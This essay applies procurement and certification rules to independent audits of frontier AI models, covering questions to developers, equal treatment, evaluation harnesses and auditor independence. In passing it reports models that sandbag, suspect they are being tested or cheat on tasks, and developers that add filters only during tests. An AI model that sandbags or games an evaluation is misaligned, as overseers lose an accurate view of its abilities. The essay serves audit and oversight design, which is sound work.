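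Gaile, in *Essay competition 'If I could change one thing in public procurement regulation'*, objects that the rule is too vague for the people who apply it. Gaile, a procurement lawyer who was writing a doctorate on the subject, admits to being unsure whether a bidder may correct a given error. Latvia ran 3,677 open tenders in the first nine months of 2021. Gaile calculates that if one error in each had taken an hour of legal reading, officials would have spent 459 working days on the question. AI auditors will have far fewer cases but no rulings to consult, so they have even more reason to sort the likely answers in advance.

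### The American line and its recent rewrite

US federal buyers classify their exchanges with bidders by whether the bidder may revise its offer. Under section 15.306 of the old Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, *clarifications* were limited exchanges in which a bidder could explain parts of its proposal or resolve minor errors. They could not be used to correct deficiencies or material omissions, according to a decision reproduced by Wifcon, a website on federal contracting. *Discussions* did allow revisions. Under another decision on Wifcon, an exchange also counts as discussions if the buyer needs the information to decide whether the proposal is acceptable.

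That last criterion would work badly for auditors, because nearly every question worth asking a developer is essential to the verdict. The whole verdict may depend on the answer to "Which filters were running?", yet an honest answer doesn't change the system. Auditors should instead consider whether the answer changes the system or the record, regardless of how much the verdict depends on it.

The US government began to rewrite the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in 2025. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (Koses, 2025) sets out the new rules on exchanges for the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency. The agency has applied them since 3 November 2025.

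| | Old section 15.306 | Rewritten Part 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges that allow revision | Discussions | Negotiations |
| When clarifications can take place | When the buyer expects to award the contract without discussions | At any time between receiving proposals and awarding the contract |
| What clarifications can cover | Certain aspects of a proposal; minor or clerical errors | Also ambiguities and perceived deficiencies, weaknesses, errors or omissions |
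| Additional documents | Disputed case by case | Allowed if the price and other material elements stay the same |
| Curing deficiencies or material omissions | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The word "perceived" now lets a buyer ask whether an apparent gap is real, but the bidder may not use the answer to fill a real one. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 15 Crosswalk*, which compares the old and new text, shows that the definition of a deficiency has narrowed too. A deficiency is now any part of an offer that does not conform to a material requirement, such as one that affects price, quantity, quality or delivery. The old definition also covered a combination of weaknesses that made the risk of failure unacceptable.

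The rewritten FAR departs from the European rule on one point. According to the official *RFO FAR Part 15 Job Aid*, a buyer that seeks clarification from one bidder doesn't have to seek it from the others. An auditor would do better to follow the European rule, to treat developers equally.

The FAR has a separate rule on trivial defects in sealed bids. SamSearch's *FAR 14.405 Minor informalities or irregularities in bids* (2026), a commercial summary, explains that the buyer can let the bidder correct a defect of form, such as sending too few signed copies, or ignore it, if this doesn't harm other bidders. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 14 Crosswalk* shows that the FAR rewrite keeps the rule's title but moves it from section 14.405 to 14.306-7. An AI auditor needs a similar rule, so that an unsigned cover sheet doesn't take as much time as a missing log.

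Agencies apply these changes through temporary departures from the old text while the government consults on permanent rules. SmallGovCon (2026), a blog on federal contracting, reports that the first four of twelve planned proposals came out on 23 June 2026. They did not cover Part 14, on sealed bids, or Part 15.

### Sorting a developer's answers

For an AI test, the snapshot is the system and the developer's records as they stood when the test began. Anything that helps the auditor understand that snapshot better is a clarification.

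| What the developer supplies | How to treat it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs of the test runs | Clarification | They record what had already happened |
| The version, settings and filters in use, with deployment records | Clarification | They identify the system that the evaluator tested |
| The meaning of a term or a field in a document | Clarification | The document stays the same |
| A policy that was in force before the test | Clarification | It pre-dates the result, if the developer can prove the date |
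| A search of the training data for the test items | Clarification | The search is new but the data are old |
| Further tests of the same version by the developer | New evidence | The rules on retests apply |
| A new checkpoint | Change | It is a different model |
| A tightened filter or a new threshold for blocking answers | Change | The old result no longer describes the system |
| A policy written after the result | Change | It shows what the developer intends to do, not what it did |

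A developer may respond to the same complaint with a clarification or by describing a change. In the invented case, the developer's records show that it takes a week, not a day, to review flagged conversations. The developer may reply that the records give the date staff closed each case, and that they first read each conversation within hours. That is a clarification, and the auditor can check it against the system's access logs. If the developer replies that it hired ten more reviewers last Monday, it has described a change. The hiring may help it get a conditional pass, but it doesn't alter the finding about the period under audit.

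The table doesn't cover replies in which the developer disputes the standard rather than the facts. For example, the developer might argue that two of the six harmful answers contain only what any school chemistry book would. The developer may be right, but reviewing only the failures would skew the count, as it would with faulty tasks. The auditor should therefore decide what the agreed grading instructions mean and apply that reading to all 200 answers.

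The date of a document matters more here than in procurement, where a balance sheet is on a public register. A developer's policies and configuration files are mostly private, and there may be no record of them outside the company. The auditor can solve part of this problem before the test by asking the developer for a list of its relevant files with a *hash* of each, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes with even a small edit. If the developer later produces a policy from the list, the auditor can recalculate the hash to check whether the file has changed.

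A hash doesn't show that anyone followed the policy. A developer could also list two contradictory policies and reveal whichever turns out to help. The list should therefore give the title, purpose and status of each file, and the auditor should be free to open any of them.

### What an answer is worth

A developer's answer may sound truthful and still be weak evidence. Suppose the auditor asks whether the developer trained its model on the test requests. Every developer that didn't will say no, but 80% of those that did might also say no, often because nobody had looked. A denial would then be only 1.25 times as likely from a developer that didn't train on the requests as from one that did, so it should barely change the auditor's view.

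Now suppose the developer searches its training data with a method that finds such requests 90% of the time when they are there. If the method raises no false alarms, a search that finds nothing is ten times as likely when the data contain no such requests as when they do. These percentages are invented, but they show why the auditor should ask for the search and not just the denial. The auditor should also ask how the developer searched, since a search for exact wording would miss a paraphrase.

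It helps to ask the developer for records before opinions. A request like "Please send the filter settings for 3 to 5 June" gives the developer less opportunity to persuade the auditor than a question like "Why do you think the model did so well?"

### Results that look too good

Auditors should ask the developer about a very good test result, much as buyers have a duty to query an abnormally low bid. A very low price may come from a clever production method or from a bidder that can't deliver what it has promised. A very good test result may likewise come from good safeguards or from a faulty test, and an auditor who is relieved to see it may not look for the fault.

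Suppose the developer's own tests found 3% harmful answers, and the auditor's 200 requests produce none. If the true rate were 3% and the requests were independent, this would happen about one time in 440, so chance is a poor explanation. The auditor's requests may have been easier, the developer may have improved the model since testing it, or the auditor may have received a version with extra filters. The model may also have seen the auditor's requests in training.

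The auditor can decide before the test which results would require asking the developer for clarification. One possible rule is to ask whenever a result is so good that it would occur less than 1% of the time at the developer's reported rate of harmful answers. In this example, the auditor would ask if there were zero harmful answers but not if there were one. If the developer has no figures, the auditor could compare the model with its predecessor, although the new model may have really improved.

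An unusually low score on a capability test is suspicious. If a new model does much worse at hacking exercises than the version it replaces, the auditor should ask the developer whether the evaluator's account had restrictions that other customers' accounts don't have, and whether it had removed the safeguards as agreed.

The Slovak ruling also requires the buyer to make its question clear. If the auditor only asks for "comment on the results," even an honest developer may not know what to explain, and a dishonest one can choose what to discuss. The auditor should state the result, explain why it is surprising, and name the records that could account for it. The auditor shouldn't count the good result as a pass until it has a supported explanation.

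### Where the comparison with bidding fails

The European rulings are strict mostly because bidders compete for one contract, so a bidder that corrects its offer late may take the contract from a rival that got everything right. But two developers can both pass the same safety test, so an auditor who lets one of them explain a confusing log does not disadvantage the other, provided the other would get the same chance.

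Failing to ask also does more harm in an audit than in a tender. A buyer that rejects an unclear bid may pay more for its toll system. An auditor that doesn't ask may fail a safe model or, worse, pass a dangerous one because nobody mentioned that a filter was running only during the test. Auditors should therefore have a wider duty to ask than the one in Tideland's case. They should ask whenever a true answer could change the verdict and they could check it with reasonable effort, even if the explanation is unlikely to be simple. There is little reason to give auditors the freedom the Slovak buyer had to reject an unclear bid without asking about it.

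The ban on changes still holds, because if a developer swapped its filter, the auditor would have no result for the system with the new filter. This would be true even if every rival agreed to the swap, so the ban doesn't depend on protecting rivals.

A developer whose auditor accepts a small patch without a new test can release its model weeks before a rival whose auditor requires one. Developers will notice this when they choose auditors.

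The comparison with bidders also makes a developer's answers seem more reliable than they are. A bidder that confirms its offer is valid until September must stand by it until then, but a developer that tells an auditor "this filter is always on" has made no commitment and may switch it off the following week. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and the conditions under which they remain valid, and that they lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. An auditor who relies on the developer's word should list it as one of those assumptions.

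Piasta explains that under *Esaprojekt*, a buyer can exclude a bidder for serious misrepresentation if the bidder was negligent in a way that could have a decisive effect on the buyer's decision, without proving that the bidder meant to deceive. This standard would suit auditors dealing with false answers from developers, because they can rarely prove intent. A developer that gives the wrong filter settings without checking them misleads the auditor as much as one that lies.

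An Italian law let bidders correct irregular bids for a fee of between 0.1% and 1% of the contract's value, up to €50,000. According to Piasta, the Court in *MA.T.I. SUD* accepted that a penalty could be charged but indicated that these amounts were disproportionate, especially because they ignored how serious the defect was. An auditor can reasonably bill for the extra hours that disorderly records cause. But a penalty for each correction would discourage developers from volunteering bad news, and the auditor needs that information more than tidy records.

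### Putting the questions

After finishing its own checks, the auditor should send the developer all its questions about the result in one written list. If the questions arrive one at a time, the developer can shape its later answers to fit the verdict it expects. A single list also protects the developer from failing because of an ambiguity that nobody raised with it.

Unlike public buyers, AI auditors can give away the test by asking the developer a question. If the auditor quotes the request that produced a harmful answer, the developer can train the next version to refuse it, and the auditor can't use that item again. The auditor can often describe the topic instead, or ask for all logs from a certain hour. If the developer needs the exact wording to respond fairly, the auditor should retire the item and write a replacement.

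The deadline should depend on how long the question takes to answer. Tideland could have confirmed a date within the 24 hours that the tender rules allowed, while a search of a large training set may take weeks. The auditor should record when it asked, who answered and which documents came with the answer. If the answer changes a finding, the file should include both the original and the revised version.

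Brundage and colleagues include procedural fairness among their principles for frontier AI audits. They want companies to have "structured opportunities to correct factual errors" without unduly influencing the auditor's conclusions. They report that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They also want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria, not merely validate a company's chosen approach.

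The developer should be able to correct factual errors in a draft report, such as a wrong version number. It may disagree with a conclusion, such as a finding that the safeguards are too weak for release, but shouldn't be able to edit it. A statement such as "the model cheated" is harder to classify, because it combines a record of what the model did with a judgement about the rules of the task. The auditor could send the developer the factual part of the draft first, settle any corrections, and only then share the conclusions. Any remaining disagreement can go in an annex under the developer's name.

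### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission its own powers to question developers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires them to draw up, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission sends a request, its AI Office, which enforces these rules, may open a *structured dialogue* with the developer.

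If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. At this stage too, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer to learn about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission is to set the detailed arrangements for evaluations in secondary rules called implementing acts.

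Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has identified, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

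This arrangement keeps clarifications apart from changes fairly well, because the Commission establishes the facts under Articles 91 and 92 and deals with remedies under Article 93. But a structured dialogue can take place under all three, and a developer may well use a discussion of its safeguards to offer new ones. Article 91 also does not limit requests to documents that existed before a deadline. Officials will need to record whether each document describes the model they are investigating or a later one.

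Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing these provisions against developers from 2 August 2026. Private auditors have no such powers, so they need to secure similar rights in their contracts before testing begins. The contract should at least require the developer to answer by a fixed date, supply original records where they exist, and name the person responsible for checking each answer.

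## Treating developers equally

The access auditors negotiate can differ a lot between contracts. One developer may send its logs within a day and allow a month of testing, while another allows a week and leaves half the auditors' questions unanswered. If both systems then give harmful answers in 3% of tests, the two results aren't equally good evidence.

*Equal treatment* means handling like cases alike and unlike cases differently, unless there is an objective reason not to. It is a general principle of EU law, and public buyers have had to work out how to apply it.

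### Library books in Denmark

SKI, a purchasing body owned by the Danish state and the association of Danish municipalities, wanted suppliers of Danish books and sheet music for libraries. It split the contract into a western part and a smaller eastern part. The lowest bidder would get the west, and the second-lowest bidder would get the east, but only if it agreed to charge the winner's price. A Danish complaints board objected that this in effect let the second-lowest bidder change its price after the deadline.

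The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 13 June 2024* rejected this objection. The prices offered before the deadline had fixed the ranking, and everyone knew from the tender documents what SKI would offer the runner-up. No bidder could change its rank or the price by negotiating. Equal treatment and transparency therefore don't rule out such a scheme, as Ganado Advocates' *The CJEU on the principles of equal treatment and transparency* reports.

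The judgment also restates that the two principles require bidders to be on an equal footing both when they write their bids and when the buyer assesses them. The rules must be clear enough that all reasonably informed bidders who take ordinary care interpret them the same way.

An auditor can fairly treat two developers differently after a test if it announced the rule for doing so beforehand. For example, it may announce that any developer with an undecided result gets 300 more requests. If only one developer's result is undecided, only that developer gets a second round, and neither has grounds to complain. But if the auditor thinks of the second round only after seeing one developer's score, it has favoured that developer, even if the extra data are sound.

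Auditors should treat developers equally because unequal treatment makes the results wrong. The Court of Justice describes the aim of equal treatment as healthy competition between bidders, but that reason doesn't apply to audits, which have no single winner.

Bids in a tender also arrive by a common deadline, while an auditor may test one developer in March and another in September. To treat them alike, the auditor needs a record of what it decided in March and why. Attack methods will probably have improved by September, so reusing the March attacks would be careless, even though it would treat the developers equally. The auditor should use the best current attacks and, if the first system is still in use, run them on that one too. Otherwise, it should state in its reports that the two verdicts are based on different attacks.

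### When two developers are comparable

Two developers are in comparable situations if their results are unclear for the same reason and a wrong pass would do similar harm. A company that lets anyone download its model's weights can't withdraw them later, so its situation differs from that of a company that runs the model on its own computers. The size of the company and the friendliness of its staff are irrelevant. A record of false answers to auditors is relevant if the auditor has documented it, but a general reputation for being careless or responsible is too vague to use.

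Treating developers equally involves at least four separate things, and an auditor can get one right while getting another wrong.

| What is equal | What stays the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The limit, the grading instructions and the decision rule | The limit, if a published rule sets it by the level of risk |
| Procedure | Notice, time to answer, reviews of grading and the conditions for a retest | The content of the questions |
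| Access | The kinds of models, logs and staff that the auditor can reach | The technical means of reaching them |
| Elicitation | The effort and skill that go into getting the most out of the model | The prompts and tools that work best for each model |

Unequal treatment is harder to notice in an auditor's procedure than in the criteria, because the criteria are written down and each step of the procedure may look reasonable when the auditor takes it.

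Auditors can treat developers unequally by using different sample sizes. If an auditor applies the same limit and confidence level to two safe systems but tests one with 1,000 requests and the other with 200, the first has a far better chance of passing.

### Ten harmful answers become five

Two identical models can illustrate the effect of one-sided clarification. Each answers 100 dangerous requests, and 10 of its answers are harmful. For each model, the automatic grader misses 5 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones. Both models therefore score 10, which is correct only because the errors cancel out.

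The first developer complains that the grader is too strict. The auditor agrees to read the 10 flagged answers and clears the 5 false alarms, which lowers the score to 5%. The second developer doesn't complain, so its score stays at 10%. Under a simple 5% limit, the first developer passes and the second fails, although their models are the same. Each correction was accurate, but the auditor corrected only the errors that counted against the first developer.

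Offering the same review to the second developer would make the treatment equal, but both models would then score 5, half the true number. The auditor also has to look for harmful answers among the 90 that the grader passed for each model. If it reads all 90, it finds the 5 that the grader missed, and each score returns to 10.

With a large test, the auditor can read a random sample of the passes and scale up what it finds:

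estimated harmful answers = confirmed flags + harmful answers found in the sample × (all passes ÷ passes read)

If the auditor reads 30 of the 90 passes, each harmful answer it finds counts as three. The sample contains about 1.7 harmful answers on average (5 × 30/90), which count as 5. Adding the 5 confirmed flags gives 10, so the estimate is right on average.

The estimate from a single sample of 30 can still be far from the true figure. About 12% of the time, the sample contains none of the missed answers and the estimate stays at 5. About 20% of the time, it contains three or more and the estimate rises to at least 14. In a test 100 times as large, with the same error rates, the auditor could read the 1,000 flagged answers and 900 of the 9,000 passes. The estimated rate would then usually be within about 1.3 percentage points of the true 10%. That margin comes only from the grading, and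 the auditor has to add it to the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

Giving every developer the right to request a review doesn't ensure equal treatment. Only developers over the limit will ask for one, and a company with a large legal team will probably ask more often than a start-up. No developer has a reason to report harmful answers that the grader missed. The auditor should therefore write the review into the protocol, so that it takes place whatever the score and whether or not anyone complains.

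### One harness or several

Equal elicitation is harder, because the same tools may not elicit every model's capabilities equally well. A shared harness may lack a feature that one model depends on, and that model's score will then be too low. If each model gets its own harness, a difference between two scores may come from the harnesses rather than the models.

The choice of harness can change a model's score substantially. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported 62.7% on its Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. Both results came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference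 doesn't reflect progress in the model.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits only the 99.9% score. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, slightly overstates the harness's role. The harness accounts for the difference between the two scores, but better context management alone would not have taken a weak model to 99.9%.

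ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for danger, but if it did and the limit were 80%, Astra would be under the limit on one harness and well over it on the other. To judge danger, the auditor should use the higher score, because a capable user could build or obtain a similar harness. To rank Astra against a rival, the auditor should use the lower score, unless the rival has also had a harness designed for it.

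OpenAI makes much the same distinction in its playbook for third-party evaluations, which matches three kinds of claim with the harness that each requires.

| Claim | Harness that OpenAI recommends | When an auditor would need it |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | Comparing a dangerous capability with a limit |
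| One system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | Comparing developers |
| Safeguards withstand an attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack for the type of attacker in question | Comparing safeguard failures with a limit |

The playbook concedes that optimising a harness for every task and system would be the ideal way to draw out a model's full ability, but calls this impractical. METR's time-horizon tests use a small set of reusable harnesses for all the models in a batch, which the playbook cites as a sound use of fixed setups. When METR changed its tasks and software, it retested the models instead of comparing old scores with new ones.

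OpenAI has an interest in which harness people use. Its example of a shared harness for comparing coding agents is its own tool, Codex, which may suit its own models best. If so, using Codex for every model would help OpenAI on a public leaderboard, and would make rivals' models look safer than they are in a test of dangerous capabilities. Both comparisons would be unfair, so an auditor shouldn't test every company's models only with a harness made by one of those companies.

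The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which doesn't sell models, reaches a similar position. Its guidance separates how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about its ability. The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, where the harness matters most, but there is no obvious reason the distinction shouldn't apply to them.

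An auditor can follow both documents by running each model twice, once on a shared harness and once on the best harness available for that model. It should compare developers using the shared-harness scores and judge each developer against the limit using the higher of the two scores. This costs more, but it stops a developer from quoting the best-harness score in its advertising and the shared-harness score to its regulator.

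### Equal effort

"The same budget" can mean the same number of tokens or the same amount of money. A budget of 100 million tokens costs $200 for a model priced at $2 per million tokens and $1,000 for one priced at $10, so an attacker with $1,000 could use the cheaper model five times as much. To estimate what a criminal with limited money could do, the auditor should spend the same amount on each model. Equal tokens or equal numbers of attempts are better for comparing the models' skill. Where attempts can be repeated, OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost of each success, since a low success rate may still matter if trying again is cheap.

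Help from the developer can also make the testing effort unequal. OpenAI reports that it gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models. On a capability test, that guidance raises the score, which counts against the company. A developer that offers no advice may score lower and pass more easily. The auditor should therefore ask every developer for its best prompts and harness, and for its highest score on similar tasks. If the auditor's own score is much lower, the auditor should assume that its elicitation was too weak until it finds another explanation.

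### Access, time and the right to review

Unequal access has a similar effect, because developers often look better when they reveal less. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research use its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. From those traces, Apollo learned that GPT-5.5 often seemed to suspect it was being tested for sandbagging. If another company supplied an equally suspicious model but withheld the reasoning traces, Apollo would have only the near-perfect score, and the less open company would get the cleaner report.

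Auditors can reduce this advantage by asking every developer for the same list of materials and reporting what each one refused to provide. They shouldn't treat a result obtained without reasoning traces as equal evidence to one obtained with them. They also shouldn't give up useful access from one developer just because another has refused it, since that would leave them with less evidence.

Three weeks of attacks will usually uncover more weaknesses than three days, so a developer that supplies its model just before release benefits from being late. The auditor can start the testing period when it has a working version and the agreed documents, rather than on a date the developer chooses.

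A developer may also have the right to review a report before publication, as OpenAI did with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. If only some companies have this right, readers can't tell whether a report is mild because the system is safe or because the developer's objections changed the report. At the least, the auditor should state which companies reviewed a draft and what changed as a result.

Outsiders can seldom check any of this. Brundage and colleagues note that access usually depends on custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a 2026 paper on evaluation infrastructure, examined twelve evaluation projects but had to judge access and independence from observable signs because the contract terms were secret. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes "a lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies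 in the absence of uniform rules.

### Standard terms and open records

The simplest remedy is a standard contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, lists four areas that an agreement should cover: access rights, security and information handling, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. Clear access rights make it harder for a company to restrict a review once it has begun. According to the paper, it is hard to foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need. A standard contract should therefore include a procedure for extra requests, with the same deadline and grounds for refusal for every developer.

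The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, from September 2026, goes further on two of these points. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It calls for access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. If every frontier company accepted these terms, most of the differences in access and review rights would disappear, but the companies have no duty to comply.

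Auditors could routinely publish a log of the questions they put to each developer, with the date, the deadline, the general subject and whether the answer changed a finding. A developer could then see whether a rival had more time or more chances to explain. Removing developers' names would hide little because there are few frontier developers, and the log shouldn't reveal test items or trade secrets. The Canadian institute's advice on information sharing allows for this. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold details that would help attackers or contaminate the test.

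Blinded scoring protects against favouritism that the auditor may not be aware of. Someone removes the developers' names and mixes answers from several models before the graders see them. The graders also shouldn't know which answers the automatic grader flagged. Answers often contain the model's name or have a recognisable style, so the auditor should check whether the blinding worked by asking the graders to guess the source. With five developers, random guesses would be right about 20% of the time, so a 60% success rate would show that the blinding had failed.

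This differs from the blind testing described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In that programme, the US standards institute NIST hides the test data from developers, which guards against their training on it but wouldn't stop a grader from being more lenient with a company it favours.

### AEF-1 and the auditor's independence

An auditor who depends on one developer won't treat all developers equally. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, is meant to prevent this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites it as the work of Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues, with a first version updated in December 2025. Several of them work for evaluators such as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so evaluators have largely written their own rules. The Forum links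 to early uses of the standard by the same three organisations.

Under AEF-1, the system provider must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. One item on a checklist is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the question about simultaneous employment doesn't cover people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or are waiting for a job offer. His examples include METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing. An evaluator on the team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question was still "No", which was accurate. He links to METR's own disclosures for this claim, which suggests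 that METR told readers about the talks even though the question didn't cover them.

The general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers such cases already, but people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it, so the gap matters. Disclosure rules in other fields cover past interests as well as current ones. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. California's AB 1405 covers the previous twelve months. Neither period would cover a pending job offer, so the checklist needs a separate question about that.

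AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but, as Bak-Coleman points out, doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. This is the gap most relevant to equal treatment, although the evaluator must disclose a rival's shareholding. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the case illustrates a possible conflict of interest, not a biased verdict. An evaluator in that position might be harsh on OpenAI to please its investor, or lenient to avoid looking partisan, and readers would have no way to tell.

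American heart associations let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing product take part in the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. A similar rule would suit AI audits. Someone with ties to a rival developer could help run the test but would have no part in the verdict.

Payment can also bias auditors. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's auditor bills, has warned of a conflict of interest because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum wants to ban any payment that depends on the findings. Such a ban is the minimum, since a fee for a pass is close to a bribe. But even with a fixed fee, the auditor may hope that the developer will hire it again.

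An auditor's hope of being rehired affects developers unequally. An auditor that earns 60% of its income from one company and 5% from another risks losing much more income by failing the first. Auditors should therefore disclose what share of their income comes from each developer, and perhaps refuse work that would raise any developer's share above a fixed limit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, which has much the same effect as repeating a test in private until it passes. They also want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent research into other ways of paying for audits. The paper on embedded assessments adds rotating evaluators, which can keep them from becoming too close to a company over repeated reviews. But each new auditor has to learn the system from the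 beginning, so frequent rotation would make audits shallower.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund to which all frontier companies would contribute. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start it. A fund would weaken the link between what a company pays and the verdict it receives. But the companies would still share an interest in lenient auditors, so someone other than the contributors should decide which auditors get the money and which company each one examines.

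### Closer scrutiny for riskier systems

An obvious objection is that some systems are more dangerous than others. Examining a small translation model as thoroughly as a model that can break into computer networks would waste effort. Developers' own practice also allows for differences. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as something firms use "where appropriate" and tailor to its purpose.

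Auditors can scrutinize a more dangerous system more closely and still treat developers equally, because the systems differ in a relevant way. This holds as long as a published rule ties the extra scrutiny to a feature of the system, such as its score on a capability test, its number of users or the release of its weights. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical risk assessment as having two stages, first of capabilities and then of protections. An auditor could build on this with a rule that, for example, any model above a certain hacking score gets a safeguard test with 1,000 requests instead of 200. Every developer would know the threshold in advance.

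"Where appropriate" is too loose if the company decides what is appropriate, or if the auditor decides by instinct. An auditor who distrusts a developer will look harder and therefore find more. If each independent attack campaign has a 20% chance of breaking a system's safeguards, ten campaigns have an 89% chance of breaking them at least once, while two have only a 36% chance. Two identical systems could therefore end up with very different records, and the one with the worse record would get even more attention next time.

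An auditor can correct some of this by reporting how much testing it did alongside what it found. One break in ten campaigns and no breaks in two are compatible with the same underlying rate, but the labels "broken" and "not broken" hide that. The auditor should also give a few randomly chosen low-risk systems the full examination. If it finds as many serious faults in them as in the systems chosen under the rule, the rule is selecting the wrong systems.

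Auditors should still investigate specific suspicions about a developer. If a log shows that one developer switched on an extra filter the night before a test, the auditor doesn't need to ask every other company about its filters before looking into it. The auditor should record the evidence that prompted the investigation and apply the same standard to similar evidence about any other developer, including one it trusts.

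## Partial compliance and conditional passes

Even a thorough investigation can end with a mixed result. The hypothetical developer passed its larger safeguard test, with 60 harmful answers in 2,000, but took a week instead of a day to review flagged conversations. Nobody disputes either finding, but the auditor still has to decide whether the slow reviews should block the release, delay it or only be listed as a problem to fix.

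### Major and minor nonconformities

Certification bodies, which check organisations against published standards, make this decision by grading each failure. They mostly certify *management systems*, meaning the policies, staff and procedures an organisation uses to control its work. The international standard for these bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1 (*Conformity assessment*, 2015), defines a *nonconformity* as "non-fulfilment of a requirement". A nonconformity is *major* if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and *minor* if it doesn't.

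A nonconformity's grade determines what the client must do before it gets a certificate. European Accreditation is the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, which supervise certifiers. Its *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* sets out the relevant clause. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must review, accept and verify the repair of a major nonconformity. For a minor one, it only has to accept the client's plan, and it checks the repair at the next audit. In both cases the client has to correct the immediate problem and remove its cause.

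A company can receive a certificate even though everyone involved knows that it misses a requirement. The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, objected to this in 2018. A company's management review had left out two topics that the quality standard ISO 9001 requires. The certifier graded the omission as minor because the quality department was already dealing with both topics. The company added them to its template, promised to use the new template the following year, and got its certificate. RvA argued that any failure to meet a requirement of the standard should count as major, so that the certifier has to see the fix working before issuing a certificate. European Accreditation replied that the standard deliberately provides for two grades, and that the right one depends on the context.

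RvA has a point, because the certificate in this case was in effect a conditional pass that didn't mention its condition. But RvA's solution would delay a certificate for months over a template. An AI auditor can instead keep the two grades and list every open defect, with its repair date, in the approval.

### When small failures add up

The ISO standard notes that several minor nonconformities "associated with the same requirement or issue" could show a systemic failure, and so amount to a major one. Suppose a developer's rules require a manager to approve every change to its safety filters, and the auditor checks ten of the year's 400 changes. If one has no approval, somebody may have forgotten. If three have none, the 95% interval for the share of unapproved changes runs from about 7% to 65%, so at least 27 or so of the 400 were probably unapproved. Each missing approval is minor, but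 together they show that the developer doesn't control changes to its filters.

Under *Findings*, the certification company DNV's guide for its clients, a minor nonconformity becomes major if it persists or if the client doesn't correct it as agreed. DNV normally gives clients at most 90 days to deal with a nonconformity of either grade, although an acceptable plan is enough for a minor one.

Certifiers also use milder categories, such as "observation", which can hide a failure. European Accreditation's *Question 39.1 Findings classification* (2020) allows certifiers to use "observation" for a finding that could lead to a future nonconformity, if the auditors can clearly tell such findings apart and the certification scheme doesn't forbid it. But the auditors must first decide whether the client has failed to meet a requirement. If it has, the finding is a nonconformity, and they may not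 record it as an opportunity for improvement. The category names don't matter as long as their meanings match the standard's.

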